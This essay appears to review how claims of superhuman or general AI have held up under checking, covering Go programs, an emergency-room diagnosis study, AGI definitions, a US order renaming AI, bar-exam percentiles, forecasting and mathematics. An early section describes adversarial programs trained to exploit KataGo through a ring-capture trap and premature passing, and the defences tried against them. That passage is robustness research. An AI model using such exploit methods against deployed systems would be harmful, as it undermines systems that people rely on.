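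The evidence for Go programs is also excellent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that the program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. If the sides had been equal, the chance of that would have been about one in a million. KataGo, a later program, then beat ELF OpenGo and went on improving. The task is to win a game, and the rules decide who won, so the result doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors. The most important condition on the machine's side is search, the number of possible continuations it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 continuations per move.

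The researchers then looked for inputs on which KataGo fails. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. Ordinary Go programs become good at Go in general by playing against themselves, whereas the adversary learned only what worked against this one opponent.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. A Go player could fairly object that this exploits a technicality, so Wang and colleagues changed KataGo to pass only when passing could no longer affect the result, and trained another adversary. This one found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then captured the whole ring, apparently without KataGo detecting the danger until too late. It won more than 97%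 of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even when KataGo examined 10 million continuations per move, it lost 72% of games.

The adversarial program is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts have learned its method and can use it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, but a retrained one won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. When KataGo searched less, a different adversary won 91% of games against the same version by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason.

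For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to resist it. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, beat it in 81% of games. The third defence was a Go program built on a different type of neural network, and it was also vulnerable to the ring trap. The defences helped somewhat, because the adversaries generally won less often when the defended programs had more time to search.

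Human players can easily see and avoid the ring trap, so the machine has a weakness that people lack. The test may still be unfair, because no professional has ever had to play thousands of games against an opponent who can run a copy of their brain. Such an opponent might find embarrassing weaknesses in people too.

KataGo is still superhuman at Go against anyone who plays normally. The adversarial games are exceptions, and how much such exceptions matter depends on how a system is used. Someone who wants a strong practice partner can ignore the ring trap. High average accuracy would be less reassuring in a program that screens bank transfers for fraud, because fraudsters look for exceptions and exploit them repeatedly. The Go results do not show that any particular fraud program has such a weakness, but they are a good reason to look for one.

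### "Superhuman" in the emergency room

Medicine, unlike a game, has no rule that decides who won. In December 2024, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) posted a preprint titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They had tested OpenAI's o1-preview and concluded that it was superhuman in diagnosis, diagnostic reasoning and management reasoning (deciding what to do next for a patient). The final version, published in *Science* in April 2026 (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), dropped "Superhuman" from the title, and its conclusion instead credited language models with "substantial performance".

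The published paper describes six experiments. In five of them, Brodeur's team gave the model cases from medical journals, teaching materials or earlier studies and compared its answers with answers doctors had given in the earlier research. The most quoted result comes from five cases about how to manage a patient. The model's median score was 89%, while doctors with their usual resources had scored 34%. The model scored 97% and the doctors 74% on six diagnostic puzzles that had never been published, to keep them out of training data. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, with only six cases.

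For the remaining experiment, the team randomly selected 76 real patients who had come to the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They took the text of each patient's medical record at three points: at triage, where a nurse judges how urgent the case is; after an emergency physician's examination; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The full version of OpenAI's o1 and two experienced specialists in internal medicine read these records and each listed up to five diagnoses that could explain the patient's condition.

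Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Software had first put all the lists into the same format to hide their source, and this worked. When asked whether a list came from a person or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. A list counted as a success if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
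|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients and the physicians with 42 and 38. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two moments but not at admission.

Brodeur and colleagues stated the limits of these results. The model and the doctors worked only from text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see how much pain a patient is in. The patients were not representative of medicine as a whole. They call the emergency experiment a "proof of concept" because emergency room decisions are often about urgency and immediate treatment rather than the exact diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told NPR that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had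 spent a month in hospital (WRVO, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

Much of this caution was missing when the study was presented to the public. The press release opened with the claim that the model had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called that sentence "too optimistic" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He pointed out that the model had offered second opinions on paper and had not managed any patients. He otherwise praised the paper, and thought it was the first to show convincingly that a language model could rival clinicians at such tasks. NPR originally reported in its headline that the AI had beaten emergency room doctors, but issued a correction the next day because the study had compared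 the AI with internists.

Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, considers the comparison of o1 with internists seriously flawed. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026), she argues that emergency physicians have far more practice at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. She notes that the internists did worse than o1 at the two stages where emergency doctors usually take the lead, and about as well as o1 at admission, which internists usually handle.

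That pattern has another possible explanation. According to the preprint, the admission records included the hospital team's own assessment and plan. If those notes already named the likely disease, anyone who read them would have done well, and the gap would have closed whichever doctors took part. Only repeating the study with emergency physicians could distinguish the two explanations.

Panthagani's other main objection is to the task. An emergency doctor who sees a patient with chest pain first wants to know whether the patient could die. The doctor will therefore list a heart attack even when heartburn is more likely, and with only five places on the list, the true diagnosis may be left out. Panthagani would rather know how often the AI misses deadly conditions. The closest evidence in the paper comes from 18 teaching cases, in which Brodeur's team counted the "cannot-miss" diagnoses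 that the model and the doctors listed at triage. The model typically named 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the doctors. So on the measure that matters most at triage, the study found no evidence that the model was superhuman or dangerous, though the sample was small.

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to Science, criticizes the comparison of 89% with 34%. The scoring scheme mostly awarded points for each suitable item in an answer and deducted none for unnecessary ones. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offered 19 points spread over 22 items. A model that lists every possibility will score better on such a question than a doctor who orders only the three tests she needs. Brodeur himself has said that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest needless tests that expose a patient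 to harm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*. The preprint listed the model's wordiness as its first limitation, but the list of limitations in Science omits it.

This objection is convincing for the management cases, but much weaker for the emergency room, where nobody could list more than five diagnoses. The letter also objects to comparing the model with doctors from earlier studies. In the management experiment, those doctors answered the same five cases as the model, but different people graded their answers, so part of the 55-point gap could come from stricter marking.

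In the Science Media Centre collection, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield also noted that the paper does not show which patients the model got wrong, so its errors could be concentrated among, say, elderly people or those who speak little English. He added that doctors who used GPT-4, an older model, scored 41% on the management cases, almost the same as GPT-4 alone (42%), and suggested that they might have deferred to it. On the diagnostic puzzles, however, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who could consult it scored 76%, barely more than doctors without it, so they would have done better to defer more often. These averages don't show what individual doctors did with the advice. Finding that out requires an experiment that records their answers before and after they see it.

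Each internist also had to write more than 200 lists for patients who were not in their care, and nobody's health depended on the result. They may have put less effort into the later lists, whereas o1 does not get tired. But a real emergency room is noisy and full of interruptions, so doctors on duty might do worse than these two did.

The evidence supports a narrower but still impressive claim. Working from the written records of 76 patients later admitted to one Boston hospital, o1 included the right diagnosis or a very close one in a list of five more often than two experienced internists did, both at triage and after the emergency physician's examination. This claim specifies the task, the physicians compared, the information they had and the range of patients. The sample excluded people the hospital sent home, although triage nurses have to assess them too.

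Rodman told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' diagnostic skill holds up with real clinical data, and compared the technology to "a second set of eyes". His colleague Arjun Manrai told NPR that none of the researchers thought the results supported replacing doctors.

The emergency experiment is better evidence than anything in the preprint's abstract, and Brodeur and colleagues still write that the model outperformed the doctors, so the absence of "superhuman" from the title shouldn't be read as a retreat from the data. They also expected newer models to do as well or better, and OpenAI had already replaced o1 by the time the paper came out. The triage figures therefore probably underestimate what the best systems of late 2026 can do with the same records. To find out whether one of those systems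 is superhuman at triage itself, researchers would have to compare it with a good number of emergency physicians, include the patients who went home, and count the deadly conditions that each side missed.

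## What do "general" and "superintelligent" claim, and can the claims be tested?

Researchers can test whether a model is superhuman at triage because triage is a single task and the hospital later finds out what was wrong with most patients. "General" and "superintelligent" are claims about a range of tasks. Before anyone can test them, someone has to decide which tasks count and how many a system may fail, and people who use these words have made different choices.

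### Four definitions of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, rates a system by the range of tasks it can do and by how well it does them compared with skilled adults. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which should include learning new skills. The top level is a system that outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest level of AGI, "emerging", so by their scheme a weak form of AGI already existed that year.

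*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, measures abilities instead of tasks. It uses ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, visual processing, speed and storing long-term memories. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories.

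OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in a 2026 essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. The definition leaves open whether plumbing and nursing count.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In his 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that with enough training data, a developer can get a high score on almost any known task. He cares more about how efficiently a system picks up skills that its training did not cover.

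Definitions of AGI vary even within one company. According to Toner's list, OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", a definition that includes neither work nor autonomy. Google DeepMind's definition covers "most cognitive tasks", while that of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, covers all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, so a system could meet the company's definition years before it met his.

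### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical AI system beats 99% of professionals in written exams in law, medicine and mathematics, and does at least as well as the median skilled adult on 80 of 100 cognitive tasks drawn at random. But it forgets everything when a conversation ends, and it needs thousands of attempts to learn an unfamiliar video game that a teenager picks up in an hour. Many jobs depend on remembering what happened last week, so the system outperforms people at only 40% of paid work, measured by value.

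| Definition | The system's result | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" level | 80 of 100 tasks | Yes, unless learning new skills is a strict condition |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 70% overall, with zero for storing memories | No |
| OpenAI's charter | 40% of paid work | No |
| Chollet | Thousands of attempts to learn a simple game | No |

Now suppose engineers give the system a lasting memory. Its ability score rises to 80%, and its share of paid work jumps to 55% because it can keep track of clients and projects. It now meets OpenAI's definition but still fails those of Hendrycks and Chollet. One newspaper could report that AGI had existed before the upgrade, another that it arrived with the upgrade, and a third that it had not arrived, and each would be right under its own definition.

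### The case that AGI is already here

People who think AGI has arrived usually compare AI with individual people rather than with an ideal. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made an early version of this argument in 2023. They tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* they concluded that one could reasonably view the model as an early but still incomplete AGI, though they acknowledged gaps, for instance in planning. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of the model, so the evaluation was far from independent.

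In a February 2026 comment in Nature titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego answer yes. By general intelligence they mean enough breadth across many domains and enough depth within them. They argue that a system can have this without being perfect or able to do everything, since no person is either, and without working the way a human mind does. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they do, and Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines. They cite a version of the Turing test in which judges chatted with a person and a program and had to say which was the person. The judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of cases.

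This argument is strong against anyone who demands from a machine what no human could do, but it is harder to say what would count as evidence against it. A defender can excuse a model that cannot remember yesterday by pointing to people with amnesia, and one that misreads pictures by pointing to people who cannot see. Each excuse is fair on its own, but together they can explain away almost any failure. Opponents can similarly dismiss each new success by adding another requirement. Either side could fix this by writing down in advance how many failures, on which tasks, would change its mind.

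### The case for dropping the term

Toner thinks people disagree about whether AGI has arrived because the term has outlived its usefulness. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When people coined the term in the early 2000s, each program did one thing, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. Every version of AGI was far away in roughly the same direction, so it did little harm that people meant different things by it. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still think it is a decade or more away.

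Her argument depends on the fact that AI's abilities have grown unevenly. If systems had progressed at the same pace in every subject, from the level of a preschool child to a high-school student and then a PhD graduate, they would have met the various definitions at about the same time, and the differences between the definitions would hardly matter.

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, the computer scientist Togelius (2025) argues that nobody can define AGI well. He rejects the definition "able to solve every possible problem" because a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem, rules it out. The best definition he can construct is a system that could do 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical ones, after minimal instruction, and match an average professional on quality, speed and cost.

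Togelius then criticises his own definition. Which tasks are economically important depends on the technology people already have. Monks once copied books by hand for a living, and typesetters had a trade until desktop publishing. Taken literally, he writes, the definition means that civilisation has reached AGI several times. He is right that the list of tasks keeps changing, but his conclusion seems exaggerated, because no printing press or spellchecker did 90% of the mental work of its day, let alone after a single example. One repair is to fix the date and ask for 90% of the tasks that were valuable in January 2025. Togelius accepts that this defines something but finds it too short-lived for such a famous concept. The other is to include every task that will ever become valuable, which nobody could test without waiting for decades.

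The dated version deserves more credit than he gives it. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods from a particular year and replace the basket when people start buying other things, without concluding that prices are undefinable. A test based on a dated basket of jobs could clearly be passed or failed, though it would not tell us whether "AGI" in some timeless sense had arrived.

Togelius's complaint that the word misleads is more persuasive. When someone predicts AGI by a certain year, one listener may imagine autonomous robots and another a godlike being, while the speaker means a language model that writes very good Python code. The word also implies that general intelligence is a single quantity and that AGI will arrive on a particular day. He says both could be true, but people should argue for them openly instead of assuming them through their choice of words.

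Chen, Toner and Togelius could agree on every test score and still disagree about AGI, because their dispute is about the word. Chen and colleagues apply it to today's systems, and the other two would rather not use it. Chollet asks a factual question, how quickly a system learns something new. An experimenter can answer it by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar game and counting the attempts each needs. Togelius's doubt that intelligence is a single quantity is also about facts, and can be tested by checking whether the models that do best at law also do best at visual puzzles and memory tasks. If they do, one number describes them fairly well, and if not, it leaves out a lot.

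Toner suggests that people who want to keep talking about big changes name the change they mean. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. Observers could recognise these much more easily than AGI, though another item on her list, conscious AI, has no agreed test. As a single word for something far beyond today's systems, she recommends "superintelligence", which she finds vague but distant enough to be useful. One reader replied that misleading definitions of that word were already starting to appear.

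### Does "artificial intelligence" name anything?

The linguist Emily Bender wants to discard the term "artificial intelligence" as well. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and she considers it a marketing term from the start, used to group projects as different as programming languages and artificial neurons. Today it covers programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces, as well as systems that supposedly recognise criminals by their faces. In Bender's view, the common name suggests that one flexible technology does all this, when these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose.

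This is correct for most of her list, and it matters to anyone judging a product. One program's success at predicting protein shapes is no evidence that another program can find criminals in a set of photographs. The seller of the second program benefits if customers think of both as "AI".

But Bender's claim is wrong about large language models. She lists translation software and language models as separate technologies, yet the same chatbot can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract. A buyer can confirm this in an afternoon by giving one model all three jobs. Bender distinguishes three things researchers mean by generality: a system works on data it has not seen before, one method can train many specialised systems, or a machine learns as flexibly as a person. Language models fit between the last two, since a single trained system does many jobs, whether or not it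 learns new ones as a person would.

Bender also disagrees with Chen about what counts as evidence. She holds that scores on a finite set of test questions support a claim of ability only if a theory explains how the system gets its answers. By Chen's reasoning, good performance over a wide enough range is evidence by itself. Bender's caution makes sense when a benchmark's questions have leaked or cover a narrow range. But her requirement is too strict as a general rule, because mathematicians can check a machine's proof line by line without a theory of how the machine found it.

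### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

While scholars argued over whether to retire the old terms, the US government replaced one of them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. According to the text quoted by the tracking website Inside the Suits in *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms where the order applies.

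The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI. According to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that predicts bus arrival times would seem to qualify. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and the law firm Wiley concludes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not which technologies federal law covers.

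Trump gave several reasons for the name. He had tried it out at the United Nations a week earlier, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. In the order, he argued that frontier systems now do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. In early December, he called the new name "a much more accurate term" and added that the technology "might be too super" at times.

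The order's argument about frontier systems is reasonable, since nobody in 1956 had programs that could prove famous conjectures. But the argument covers only the strongest systems, while the order applies the name to all of them. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The term does not describe even a goal for the bus program. The order has also given the term a modest technical meaning alongside its grand everyday one, a combination that LaCroix and colleagues call strategic polysemy.

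Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the definition of AI. No draft seems to have become public by early December, but he may still have met the deadline, because the order required him only to submit the proposal to the President. On the day the proposal was due, Trump criticised the Fox News journalist Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence". Trump has also said that the new term will be mandatory in the United States, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

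Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that describes an international agreement as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence, but six of the 12 research projects it listed had "AI" in their names. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal State Department cable that extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged.

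Some of this is ordinary delay, since the order sets no date for the switch. According to Inside the Suits, on October 2 AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By October 29, the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The White House has also gone further than the order required by renaming things that already existed. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists orders from 2025 among its "executive orders on Super Intelligence", so the label now covers systems that were on the market long before the government adopted it.

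Other confusion will last longer, because people outside the executive branch still use the word in its older sense. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that superintelligence surpasses the best human minds "across virtually every field". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, two progressive members of Congress, proposed a ban on superintelligence six days before the order. They meant one type of AI, but someone who learned the word from a federal website could think they want to ban chatbots and bus-timetable software. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. Lieu's usage would at least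 separate some systems from others, although he did not explain how to tell when a model is close.

### What a test could refute

In its older sense, "superintelligent" is easier to refute than "general". It requires a system to surpass the best people in virtually every field, so a handful of ordinary fields in which specialists still beat the system are enough to refute the claim. Confirming it is much harder, because that requires a list of fields and a rule about how many exceptions "virtually" allows. Adding a number does not necessarily make the claim easier to test. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans in every field. His worry about losing control may be sound, but without a unit of smartness, no test could distinguish a thousandfold lead from a hundredfold one.

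The government's version cannot fail. A translation program that turns every sentence into nonsense still makes decisions for an objective set by people, so it still counts as Super Intelligence. "AGI" is in between. A system can clearly fail Hendrycks's definition or a dated basket of jobs, but a speaker who uses the term without defining it can choose a definition after seeing the results.

A label that applies to every product also tells a buyer nothing about any one of them. Suppose a benefits agency needs software that misreads no more than 2 claims in 100, and that 3 of the 10 products on sale are good enough. The chance that a labelled product is good is

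P(good | label) = P(label | good) × P(good) / P(label)

If all ten products carry the label "SI", P(label | good) and P(label) both equal 1, so the chance that a labelled product is good stays at 3 in 10. If an independent tester certifies all three good products and, by mistake, one of the bad ones, the chance that a certified product is good is 3 in 4.

The tester's certificate is useful because most bad products fail to get it. To learn as much from a seller who says "general" or "super", the agency would have to ask which task the word refers to, which people the program was compared with, under what conditions, and on what range of inputs. It would then have to run a few hundred of its own old claims through the program.

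## How have bold claims and bold dismissals fared when checked?

A benefits agency can test a seller's claim on its own files. Specialists usually check the best-known claims about AI in public, examining the details after newspapers have reported the result. Some of these claims proved smaller than first reported, others held up, and some confident dismissals were also wrong.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

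When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure. In its technical report, OpenAI called its percentiles conservative, which implied that the true figure might be higher.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the figure in OpenAI's documents. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The best lead was a footnote in which the researchers who ran the simulated exam referred to an online percentile chart. One such chart, for the Illinois exam of February 2019, puts a score of 300 out of 400 at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 had scored 297 or 298.

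February is an unusual month for a bar exam, because most of the people who sit it then failed in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same result looks much better against the February group. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against several groups, for the whole exam and for each half of it:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
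|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. He estimates that 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So 31 of every 69 people who pass score below GPT-4, or 45%, though his abstract gives 48%. These percentiles are approximate because the calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and he had to infer its width from New York's pass rate.

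He also checked the score itself. On the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct over 50 runs, nearly matching the original study's 75.7%. The essay score was harder to trust. The original graders were lawyers who had not been trained to mark this exam. They reported using no official marking scheme and compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers whose own marks were unknown.

The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Nobody disputes that GPT-4 passed, since its score of 297 is enough in every jurisdiction that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024). Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, would have ranked around the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers. So a reader who concluded from the correction that GPT-4 was no real advance would have made a bigger mistake than OpenAI did.

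Even a correct percentile would leave open how well the exam measures the ability it is said to measure, which is called its construct validity. Martínez points out that practising lawyers do not spend their days answering multiple-choice questions, and that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state. His percentiles are for GPT-4 and do not apply to the much stronger models that have since replaced it.

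### A "superhuman" forecaster

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, presented a forecasting program called FiveThirtyNine under the title *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. The program combined GPT-4o with a web search. The centre tested it on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The program was right on 87.7% of them and the combined forecast of the site's users on 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

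Testing a forecaster on past events is risky because the answers may already be in its training data or in a web page that somebody updated after the event, a problem researchers call contamination. The centre had tried to prevent this by limiting the search to older pages and relying on GPT-4o's official training cutoff of October 2023. But Danny Halawi, a researcher who had built his own forecasting system, found that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, which was the answer to one of the test questions.

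Halawi then ran the centre's code on 324 newer questions and compared Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The program scored 0.195 and the human crowd scored 0.141, so the crowd was clearly more accurate on these questions.

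Forecasting contests avoid the problem of leaked answers because the events have not happened yet. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A program could win a single contest by luck, especially when many enter. A separate comparison tested a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best programs on questions from May to August. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by about 20 points.

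A tie means the test could not show which team was better, so it does not support calling AI "superhuman" compared with professionals working together. But the best programs now forecast better than most people who enter such contests. The 2024 announcement was wrong about the program it described, but language models could forecast within two years, despite what some may have concluded from that program's failure.

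### Erdős problems, solved and unsolved

Some recent claims about AI in mathematics have been embarrassing, and others impressive. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, keeps a website that lists many of them as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

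Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, who had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, acknowledged that the model had found existing solutions and added that searching the literature is hard work. He had a point, since old results can be hard to find in obscure journals that use different terminology. A tool that finds them saves mathematicians a lot of time, but Weil's post had not described the work as a literature search.

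The next big claim about an Erdős problem came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture from 1946. Erdős had conjectured that, for points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can hardly grow faster than the number of points. This time the company had shown the work to several mathematicians first, and it published their reactions. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the Fields Medalist Tim Gowers, who called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". OpenAI chose whom to ask, so this was not fully independent evaluation, but Gowers and the others staked their own reputations on their assessments. According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

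Sober descriptions went out of date almost as quickly as exaggerated ones were shown to be wrong. In mid-April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that mathematicians who once dismissed the models as too error-prone were now proving new results with them, though none was "a world-beating breakthrough". That was a fair summary at the time, but it was outdated about five weeks later.

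### The summer of 2026

Around the beginning of August, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had solved ten major open problems. One of them concerned quantum parallel repetition, roughly the question of how quickly the chance of winning a game falls when two players who share quantum particles must win many copies of it at once. Yuen, who had spent a couple of years on this problem as a graduate student, began his reaction, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), with "Wow" and described a complicated mix of feelings. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Ten solutions are impressive however many attempts failed, but the number of failures matters for predicting how the model will do on an eleventh problem.

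In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Two mathematicians had worked on it for a year using publicly available models but had not fully solved it. According to MIT Technology Review (2026), OpenAI then used an internal model and about 10,000 agents, spent several million dollars and finished in days.

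Later that month, Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026) with Bender, the linguist who wants to discard the term "artificial intelligence". They argued that companies had exaggerated their mathematical results and their models' hacking abilities, and that the claims looked much weaker once experts examined them. They also objected to phrases such as "rogue models", which they said make a product sound powerful while shifting responsibility away from the company that built it.

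They wrote that Astra's mathematical results first impressed mathematicians, who later found them less new than they had seemed. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that summarised the article, they also wrote that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published a statement suggesting that the company had used other people's work without proper credit.

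Some of this criticism has held up. Whether OpenAI gave people proper credit is a serious question, and a correct proof does not settle it. Gebru and Bender were also right that mathematics and programming are convenient fields for training models because a computer can check the answers, so success there tells us less about fields where it can't. But their conclusion about capability was already hard to defend when they published it. Critics questioned how new some of Astra's results were, but this did not invalidate the disproof in May, which Gowers had examined, and a dispute over who deserves credit for a solution presupposes that the problem was solved.

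Their position became even harder to defend in the weeks after the article. On October 1, Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in computer-checked proofs at Imperial College London, wrote in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that language models were solving hard problems "which humans could not". Buzzard is openly excited about the technology. On October 6, OpenAI released much more for people to check.

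### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven, a remarkable rate given that specialists had failed to solve many of them for decades. On most of the problems, it made no progress worth publishing.

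The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). That is 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but it counts only those in which someone found an error within a day. We also don't know whether human papers would do better. When the start-up Axiom Math translated the proof of one enormous theorem into computer-checkable form, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*).

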